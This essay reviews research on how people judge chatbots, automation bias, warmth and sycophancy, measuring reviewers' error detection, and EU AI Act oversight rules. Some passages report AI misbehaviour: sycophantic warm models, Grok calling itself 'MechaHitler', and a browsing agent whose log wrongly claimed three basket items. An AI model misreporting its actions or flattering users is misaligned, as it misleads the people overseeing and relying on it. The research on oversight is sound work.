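Some people have spent far more time with chatbots than Tomas has, and claim to know them in ways that short tests can't capture. One of the best known is janus, a pseudonymous writer who has explored language models through very long, open-ended conversations. Marks and colleagues credit janus, among others, with describing models as simulators of characters in 2022, well before researchers found much evidence for this inside the networks. Marks and colleagues also appeal to their own experience, writing that assistants like Claude are "shockingly human-like". People who spend this much time with models may notice patterns that no experimenter has yet thought to look for.

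Simon Willison's blog describes a user whose suspicion about a chatbot turned out to be right. The user, who worked heavily with language models, was used to Claude models inventing parts of their instructions. But when Claude 4.5 Opus produced a section called "soul_overview", it seemed too specific to be invented. He generated the response ten more times and got the same text, apart from one missing remark in brackets. Amanda Askell of Anthropic later confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document of this kind. The user knew from experience what an invention usually looks like, but he also ran a test that could have proved him wrong, and he still needed the company's confirmation to be sure.

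Most claims of this kind get no such confirmation. People are more likely to remember and share a striking exchange than a dull one, and few record their failed predictions. Marks and colleagues do not report how many of their own predictions failed. The insights that later proved correct may be a small share of what devoted users have believed about their chatbots.

Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a chatbot with memory also adapts to its user, so by the 500th conversation the user is responding partly to something their own messages helped create. Someone who writes intimate, philosophical messages may get similar replies and take them for the chatbot's true nature. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations in particular can push a model away from its usual character, so the users closest to it may see its least typical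 behaviour. Karny and colleagues warn that a model's disposition can drift over a long conversation while its tone stays the same, leaving the user no sign of the change.

This matters much more if Tomas claims to know what his chatbot is like in general, or how it will respond to something new, than if he only wants to predict its replies to his usual sort of message, since he has learned from those replies. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* adds that treating AI like a person may often work surprisingly well but can hide differences between systems.

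Companies also replace and adjust their models, sometimes without telling anyone. Fabes and colleagues note that such a change can alter how the relationship feels without the user knowing that anything happened. The name, the notes about his father and the friendly greeting may stay the same, so Tomas would have little reason to doubt what he learned from the old model. Changes can be drastic. Anthropic's *persona vectors* recalls that for a brief period the chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler", and describes the source of models' character traits as "poorly understood".

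No one seems to have published an experiment on how users' mental models change after a chatbot is updated. Some of what users learn probably stays useful, such as giving the background first. Their expectations about which questions a model gets wrong are likely to go out of date much sooner, because developers work on fixing those mistakes.

### Phrasing a request and judging an answer

Suppose Tomas wants the chatbot to draft a letter to his landlord about a broken boiler. He knows from experience that the letter will be too apologetic unless he asks for a firm tone, and will run to a full page unless he sets a limit. He specifies both and gets a good letter. Behavioural understanding is all he needs here, because he has seen many similar letters, can judge the result by reading it, and can ask again if his prediction is wrong.

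The same week, his father's doctor prescribes a new painkiller, and Tomas asks the chatbot whether it is safe to take with a blood thinner. He can predict that the reply will be kind, include a short list, and ask how his father is doing. But he can't predict whether it will be correct, because he has never checked its answers about medicines, and a wrong answer could be just as kind and well organised as a right one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident, wrong answer to one that looks similar. Hundreds of good letters and recipes are therefore weak evidence that this reply will be correct, even if they make Tomas feel that he knows what to expect.

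A pharmacist who uses the same chatbot every day and checks its answers might know quite well which questions about medicines it gets wrong. She would have learned this the way the French speakers learned about the translation system, and she might do so without being fond of the chatbot or knowing how a neural network works.

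## Do people check a chatbot less when they trust it or feel close to it?

Nobody checks everything a chatbot tells them, and Tomas doesn't need to look up how long to boil an egg. Skipping a check does harm when the answer is wrong, the user could have found that out, and he acts on it anyway. According to the last claim in the chain, people do this more often when they wrongly believe they know how the chatbot works. But long before modern chatbots, psychologists found people skipping checks with machines that had no friendly manner.

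### Automation bias

In the 1990s, airline cockpits were getting more computers that monitored the plane and advised the crew. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka noticed that people sometimes followed such advice instead of looking at the instruments, and called this automation bias. It leads to two kinds of mistakes. A pilot makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the computer did not flag.

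In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students carried out a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention and recommended a response. The gauges were always right, and the computer was nearly always right. When the computer failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, students with the computer missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases.

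Doctors can make the same mistakes with software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. A radiologist may order a biopsy of healthy tissue because of a false mark, or overlook a tumour because the software didn't mark it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of medical software and calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Suppose Tomas asks his chatbot to review an insurance contract. If he signs because it wrongly told him a clause was harmless, he makes an error of commission. If he misses a cancellation fee because the chatbot's summary left it out and he never read the contract, he makes an error of omission. The omission may be harder to avoid, because a fluent summary looks complete.

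Most experiments with chatbots record only whether people agree with wrong advice, not whether they checked it. One person might open three websites, find that they contradict one another, and side with the chatbot, while another might accept its answer at once. Both give the same wrong answer, but only the second skipped the check. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to watch what people do before answering.

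### Does a warm manner reduce checking?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil, along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The rest had a warm one that gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

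After the task, participants also rated how much they trusted chatbots for finding information. The table shows how the chatbot's warmth and people's trust were related to what they did, in odds ratios calculated from the study's results. A ratio of 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved.

| What people did | Warm chatbot, compared with neutral | Trust higher by one standard deviation |
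|---|---|---|
| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.5 (not significant) | 2.7 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 (not significant) | 0.3 |
| Opened an ordinary website | 0.6 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 1.9 (not significant) | 1.7 |

Warmth did not significantly change any kind of checking, but the study could have missed a large effect because most people behaved the same way on every question. For example, 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The results are compatible both with a warm chatbot cutting the odds of opening a website to a tenth and with it tripling them.

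Warmth did make people more likely to agree with wrong answers. If someone had a one-in-three chance of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer, doubling the odds would raise that chance to about one in two. The researchers suggest that people who found conflicting information were unsure what to believe, and that a friendly tone made them more likely to side with the chatbot without their noticing. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth, and four of them counted it as a reason not to.

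Warmth significantly increased agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers (*p* = 0.030). Its effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), so we can't conclude that warmth matters only when the chatbot is wrong. It may make people a bit more agreeable in both cases. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, perhaps because some of them would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

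If the effect on agreement is real, it doesn't require people to check less. These users may have checked the chatbot's answer as much as anyone else, then given it more weight than it deserved.

A second experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), found no such effect. In it, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

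All versions of the assistant used the same arguments. Some versions were warm, with praise and emojis, and some were personalised, explaining the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Neither warmth nor personalisation had a significant effect on these decisions, alone or together.

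The researchers also asked people to rate their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. The plain assistant lowered this confidence the most. Adding only warmth or only personalisation made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, while the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers think praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or made the assistant seem less competent. Personalised answers were also longer, with analogies that added nothing about the budget.

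This experiment can't show whether warmth makes people accept mistakes, because the question had no correct answer and nobody recorded whether people checked anything. It also had no human adviser who made the same arguments after the experts had spoken, so people may have changed their minds because the arguments were good or because they heard them last, rather than because they came from an AI. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a few friendly phrases reliably make people defer to a chatbot.

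In both experiments, the friendliness lasted one session and consisted largely of emojis and compliments. Participants also rated the neutral versions as fairly warm, at 4.8 and 4.5 out of 7. The experiments therefore can't show what months of rapport, like Tomas's with his chatbot, would do.

### Liking a chatbot and thinking it competent

The odds in the table changed much more with trust than with warmth. People may trust a chatbot because they like it or because they think it is good at its job, and the second reason seems to matter more.

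*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* compared how a chatbot's warmth and competence affect trust. Each of its 115 participants had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence, with three levels of each. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a 7-point scale. The same change in warmth raised it by 0.6 points, nearly all of it between the cold and moderately warm versions.

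The comparison depends on how extreme the versions were. A deliberately incompetent chatbot gives people a strong reason to distrust it, and few products are that bad. Differences in warmth might matter relatively more among the chatbots people use.

For the other 57 participants, the researchers varied two kinds of empathy. Participants trusted a chatbot about half a point more when it seemed to understand what the user was thinking and feeling, but no more when it seemed to share those feelings. So Tomas may trust his chatbot more because it seems to understand his worries about his father than because it sounds sad about them. But the researchers did not measure whether people checked the chatbot's answers, and someone can trust a chatbot and still look up what it tells them.

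*Personalized to Persuade* reports similar results. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to side with it against the experts, but emotional trust, such as feeling comfortable relying on it, did not significantly predict their decisions. The researchers measured both kinds of trust after the decision, so people may partly have been justifying the choice they had just made.

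*The Decision to Verify* found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary website, and more likely to put further questions to the chatbot whose answer was in doubt. Trust may have led people to check less, but checking may also have lowered their trust. They rated their trust at the end, when those who had looked things up had already caught the chatbot making mistakes.

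People who use a chatbot for a long time might come to trust it enough to stop checking its answers. In the same study, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33). One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". This trust sounds more like habit than affection. It may also be reasonable if the chatbot has usually been right, although it doesn't protect the user when the chatbot is wrong.

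Checking didn't help much in this study either. People who opened more ordinary websites did not get more questions right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results. People who consulted other AI sources got more right, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more of these sources than usual, so they may just have been more careful or capable.

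Warmth could do harm even if people checked just as often. The warm and neutral chatbots in these experiments gave the same answers or arguments, but outside the laboratory a warm chatbot may make more mistakes. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A user who checks one answer in ten will miss more errors if the chatbot makes more of them.

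Sycophancy may also increase trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 1,604 participants considered conflicts with other people. They rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. This is evidence about trust, not checking. But people have little reason to check an answer they already agree with, and a sycophantic chatbot gives many such answers.

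### Confidence in the answer and in oneself

People can also skip checking an answer because they feel sure that it is right or that they understand the topic, even if they have no opinion about how the chatbot works.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also get an answer from an AI, which the researchers had chosen because it was nearly always wrong about such details.

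In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with it only 3%. Across the experiments that didn't pay for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. So the AI's wrong answers replaced correct answers people would have given on their own, as well as cases where they would have declined to answer. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI.

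Money helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the one shown in the table, they saw a reminder of this beside every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
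| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI for fewer answers (4.5 out of six, compared with 5.3) and got more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this to earlier research on automation bias, which found that people followed wrong advice less often if they had to account for their accuracy. Some over-reliance therefore seems to come from a lack of effort, and people can try harder when they have a reason to.

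Participants had no relationship with this AI. They never learned its name, and in most of the experiments they saw answers that the researchers had saved in advance. Even when the AI's answers appeared without anyone asking for them, people rarely declined to answer (1%, compared with 35% without AI). This effect therefore does not require rapport.

The participants' trust was understandable, however, because chatbots are right about most things and nobody had told them that this one would fail. Newer models often answered most of these film questions correctly. The study shows what happens when people give their usual trust to an unreliable source, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

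People may struggle to tell which of a chatbot's answers are doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. In the first set of experiments, participants read the model's normal explanations. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers would have picked out the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so those probabilities contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

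Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, so they were able to use warnings about uncertainty.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This was partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of them right, so anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would have guessed too high. Being more suspicious would not have helped much. When participants rejected a model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They lacked the knowledge to correct the model's answers and had no other source to consult.

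A chatbot can also make people overrate their knowledge of a topic. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, students who got explanations from ChatGPT showed the largest gap between how well they expected to explain the topics and how they rated their own explanations afterwards. They also explained the topics less accurately than students who had read the same texts without a chatbot. Getting the texts from a chatbot therefore seems to have left students with more confidence and less knowledge, perhaps because they paid less attention. The study had only 102 students in three groups, so the result needs repeating.

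Test-takers can similarly overrate their own performance. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 reasoning problems from the admission test for American law schools. In their second experiment, with 452 people, those who used ChatGPT got an average of 13.3 problems right but thought they had got 17.1. Those without ChatGPT got 9.7 right but thought they had got 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems, so this experiment gives no sign that ChatGPT made people more overconfident.

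In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked 246 users how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would have solved alone, which is more relevant to how well people understand the chatbot. They guessed 16.5 on average before the test and 17.7 afterwards, but the true figure was about 13.7. A few people seem to have given impossible answers above 20, so these averages are rough. Still, working through the problems with ChatGPT did not correct their overestimate. They had not been told their scores, and a wrong answer to a reasoning problem can look convincing.

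### Does feeling that one understands a chatbot reduce checking?

None of these experiments changed how well people felt they understood a system and then measured whether they checked it less. The available evidence is correlational, and most of it concerns trust or agreement.

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. In its survey, 342 people in South Korea rated an AI system they had used. Those who felt they understood how it worked trusted it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match). Trust was more strongly linked to how accurate they thought the system was (0.49). People who trusted the system more were also surer that their trust was justified, and those who were surer reported relying on it more.

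The hypothesis predicts this order of events, but multiplying the links gives a connection of only about 0.15 between felt understanding and reliance. All the answers came from one questionnaire, which may have made every link look stronger. Rehman did not test whether anyone's understanding was correct. Reliance is also different from a lack of checking, since a careful person may rely on a system every day because he has checked it often.

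The loan experiment by He and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because people's feeling of understanding and their tested understanding were both associated with less resistance to wrong advice.

After each question, participants in *The Decision to Verify* rated how difficult it was for the chatbot, a judgment that involves understanding the system. Those who thought a question was hard for it were more likely to open ordinary websites and much less likely to accept its answer. People therefore seem to act on their beliefs about what a chatbot can do, but these participants' beliefs were poor. Their doubts helped them reject wrong answers but led them to reject even more right ones, and on balance they did slightly worse. However, some may have decided that a question was hard only after finding websites that disagreed with the chatbot.

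If misplaced confidence about AI reduces checking, people who know a little about AI might be more at risk than people who know nothing. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) found some support for this. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them a suggestion from a human or an AI and let them change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

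Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect. A little knowledge may make people think they know what an AI can do without helping them predict when it will fail. The experiment did not measure that misplaced confidence, so the curve could have another cause. For example, people who have read a little about AI may mostly have read about its successes. The result also may not apply to someone who has talked with a chatbot for months, because an aircraft-spotting program doesn't keep its users company or explain its answers.

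Studies of chatbots have usually asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI, with mixed results:

| Study | What went with higher self-rated knowledge of AI |
|---|---|
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Siding with the assistant against the experts more often, despite trusting its competence less |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Overestimating one's test score slightly more (a correlation of 0.21, for technical knowledge) |
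| *The Decision to Verify* | No significant difference in checking, but more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong |

One problem may be that self-ratings mix knowledge with confidence. Someone who reports being fully familiar with a list of AI terms may know what they mean or only recognise them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own competence with AI did not predict how carefully they used a language model in a science task or how well they did on it.

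*Personalized to Persuade* mentions a study that tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it. People who scored lower were more receptive to AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* itself, people who said they knew more relied on the assistant more. If both results hold up, knowing more makes people more cautious and feeling knowledgeable makes them less so, as the hypothesis would predict. But the two studies had different people doing different things, and being open to using AI is not the same as failing to check it.

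## What does this mean for oversight by people who are not experts?

When Tomas misjudges his chatbot, he bears most of the consequences himself, but a caseworker who makes the same kind of mistake may refuse a family the benefits they need. Governments and companies count on people like her to catch an AI system's errors before they do harm. Many of these people are non-expert overseers, who check a system's outputs without training in how such systems work.

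### What overseers need to know

Most overseers who are not experts in AI are experts in something else. A teacher who checks the marks a program has given her pupils' essays, for example, has to know what makes an essay good. Behavioural understanding of the program also helps, such as knowing which essays it tends to misjudge, perhaps those with an original argument and poor spelling. She needs very little mechanistic understanding, although a rough outline of how the program works would stop her from taking its comments on an essay as proof of how it arrived at the mark.

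Researchers interviewed 17 nurses for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*. For most, the first worry was that a chatbot might "sound convincing while actually being wrong". Nurses in neonatal intensive care were particularly concerned about doses and decimal points. A nurse can spot a dose ten times too high because she knows the drug, and months of friendly conversation with the chatbot wouldn't help her do that.

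A caseworker has to know the rules, the family's circumstances and which documents the system received. If a letter about a lost job never reached the system, its recommendation can't take the job loss into account. This is basic knowledge of how the system works, but a friendly manner can distort it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people whose chatbot had no record of earlier conversations were more likely to think it remembered them if it was warm.

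Other employees manage AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how, in August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba had 302 customer-service workers supervise an agent's chats with customers while handling other chats themselves. People who supervise agents may have to judge what an agent did as well as what it produced, and should know that its account of its actions can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

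The paid raters whose preferences developers use in training also oversee a chatbot before its release. A rater who compares two answers about a painkiller needs to know which one is correct, but may have little to judge by except how well each is written.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations typically choose as overseers either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people trained to detect AI failures. Teachers, nurses and caseworkers are domain experts, but they often don't know where a particular system goes wrong. They can learn this from daily use only if they find out when it was wrong.

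### How many errors does a reviewer catch?

In an invented example, a benefits office uses a chatbot to draft answers to claimants' questions. Ines and Paul each review the same 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong. Ines catches 60% of the wrong drafts (her detection rate), so 20 wrong answers would reach claimants. Paul's detection rate is 30%, so 35 would.

Both reviewers also raise false alarms. Ines flags 10% of the 950 correct drafts and Paul flags 2%. The table compares them with someone who approves every draft without reading it.

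| | Ines | Paul | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts caught, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts let through | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 885 | 946 | 950 |

The reviewer who does no work makes the most correct decisions because wrong drafts are rare, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge reviewers. Ines catches 15 more errors than Paul but raises 76 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm might waste ten minutes, while a missed error might cost a claimant a month's rent.

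Confidence is no better as a measure. Someone who approves every draft could correctly be 95% sure of each one while catching no errors. Of the drafts Ines approves, 97.7% are correct, compared with 96.4% for Paul. Both have good reason to feel confident about any draft they approve, and neither would notice such a small difference.

They won't find out from experience either, because a draft with an error they missed looks good to them. They may hear about the drafts they flagged, if a supervisor rechecks them, but this could mislead them. Paul would learn that 15 of his 34 flags were justified (44%), while Ines would learn that only 30 of her 125 were (24%), so Paul would look like the better reviewer.

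To meastheir detection rates, the office has to know which drafts are wrong without relying on Ines and Paul. It could have a specialist check a random sample, or it could plant some errors. It would need to plant many, because with only ten, Ines would catch about six and Paul about three, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this kind of work. The theory separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones from how much evidence she wants before she objects. A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

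d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For Ines, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. For Paul, it is −0.52 − (−2.05), which is also 1.53. By this measure they are equally good at recognising errors, and Ines catches twice as many only because she objects on weaker evidence. Paul might not need more training. He might catch as many errors as Ines if his manager made clear that false alarms were acceptable.

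A chatbot's warmth might make people less willing to object without making them worse at recognising errors. This would roughly fit the result in *The Decision to Verify*, where a warm chatbot made people agree more often with its wrong answers, and perhaps with its right ones too.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also have the power to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The provider must enable them to stay aware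 of automation bias.

Knowing a system's limits could help Ines and Paul recognise more errors, and the power to override the system lets them act on those errors. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and a reviewer who is well aware of automation bias can still miss 35 errors out of 50.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use a system, called deployers. Providers must make overseers aware of the bias, but a deployer decides how many cases Ines has to review in a day. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies in practice "point to an organizational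 chart and assume that is enough".

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Article 14. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what organisations use them for, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already covers.

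Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office with an older high-risk system might therefore have almost four more years to meet the requirements.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Under the new text, they only have to "take measures to support the development" of it and need not guarantee any particular level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, especially for small companies. An employer could now comply by offering a course, even if it did not help Paul recognise errors.

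Unlike Article 14, Article 4 is not limited to high-risk systems. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, confirms in *AI literacy* that Article 4 covers organisations of any size that use general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The regulator adds that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, so employers have some reason to make sure a course works.

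Most everyday chatbots fall outside Article 14, because the classification depends mainly on what people use a system for. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. The German technical association VDE notes that the Act also excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. If Tomas asked his chatbot about a job, a medicine or an insurance contract, a deployer's duties would not apply to him, and he would be the only person overseeing it.

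### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies with this requirement. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green says the evidence suggests they can't. The promise of a human check then gives officials a false sense of security and makes a faulty system easier to adopt. If the system does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who approved the output, though she had little chance of noticing the mistake.

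Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system. He doesn't conclude that governments should automate these decisions completely.

Recent experiments give some support to his pessimism. In a European Commission study, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which people's choices between equally qualified candidates also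 reflected the racial bias in an AI's suggestions.

But discrimination is particularly hard to recognise in a single decision. A bank clerk who sees an AI reject a woman's loan application can't tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same income. Some participants in the European study may also have noticed the unfairness and accepted it, since in interviews they put their company's interests before fairness. Their behaviour doesn't show how well people would catch a wrong date or an invented rule.

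Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied errors that people could check. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the web-browsing agent for three tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts at this task ended with a wrong result. The employees were familiar with AI agents, but not with this one. They complained that the record of the agent's actions was long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the outcome.

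The researchers then designed a display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. The samples were too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the results show again that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how many errors she catches.

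Overseers' working conditions may matter as much as their abilities. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers, who officially make the final decision. One participant suggested that caseworkers might not have time to disagree with it, particularly if they have to justify each disagreement in a report that quality-assurance staff check. The study doesn't establish how often this happens. But if disagreeing means writing a report instead of clicking once, Ines may start to behave like Paul, even though she recognises errors as well as before.

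*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose the benefits office sends Ines only the drafts that the chatbot marks as uncertain, and these include 20 of the 50 wrong ones. At her usual detection rate of 60%, she would catch 12, and the other 38 wrong answers would reach claimants. The office as a whole would then catch only 24% of its errors.

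### Can organisations make oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight mostly accept that it often fails, but they blame the way organisations set it up. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), effective overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The professionals in the European study seem to have lacked at least two of these, since they had too little information to recognise discrimination and did not prioritise preventing it.

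Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn such conditions into a plan. They ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and can then intervene. They also recommend dividing the work, so that a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient while someone else looks for patterns in its errors over several weeks. At a bank, the person looking for patterns could discover the discrimination that the clerk can't see.

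Gaube and colleagues tried a form for planning oversight in four fields. In hiring, filling it in revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The form is a sensible way to find gaps, but finding them doesn't show that the resulting oversight catches more errors. The researchers also acknowledge that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly.

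There is better evidence that a well-designed tool can help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether debt cases meet the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling a court can make when the person sued doesn't respond. The assistant cited the documents to support its assessments. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points from roughly 88%, which cut their errors by almost half. They also spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Errors on one requirement, about the balance of the debt, fell by 62%.

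In this study, the AI helped people check documents, whereas Ines has to check the AI. She would probably still find a draft easier to check if each statement came with the relevant passage from the benefit rules. The assistant's accuracy also matters. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

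Green and his opponents therefore disagree more about what an organisation should have to prove before relying on oversight than about whether oversight can work. Reviewers can't tell what share of errors they catch, so Green seems right to ask for evidence first. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that Ines and Paul had both taken a course and had a stop button, but only an experiment would show that one of them lets through 20 wrong answers and the other 35.

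Few such tests have taken place in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments use artificial tasks and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in everyday work. In nursing, the review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found only two reports that evaluated nurses and AI working together in live settings. The oversight experiments described here also did not measure whether people felt close to the system, so they can't show whether rapport makes people worse at oversight.

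### The people who rate chatbots' replies

Raters affect overseers' work indirectly, because developers adjust a chatbot towards the kinds of reply raters prefer. If raters favour warm, plausible replies, later versions will be warmer and more plausible, but not necessarily more accurate. Ines would then find it harder to spot errors, because a wrong draft would read as well as a right one.

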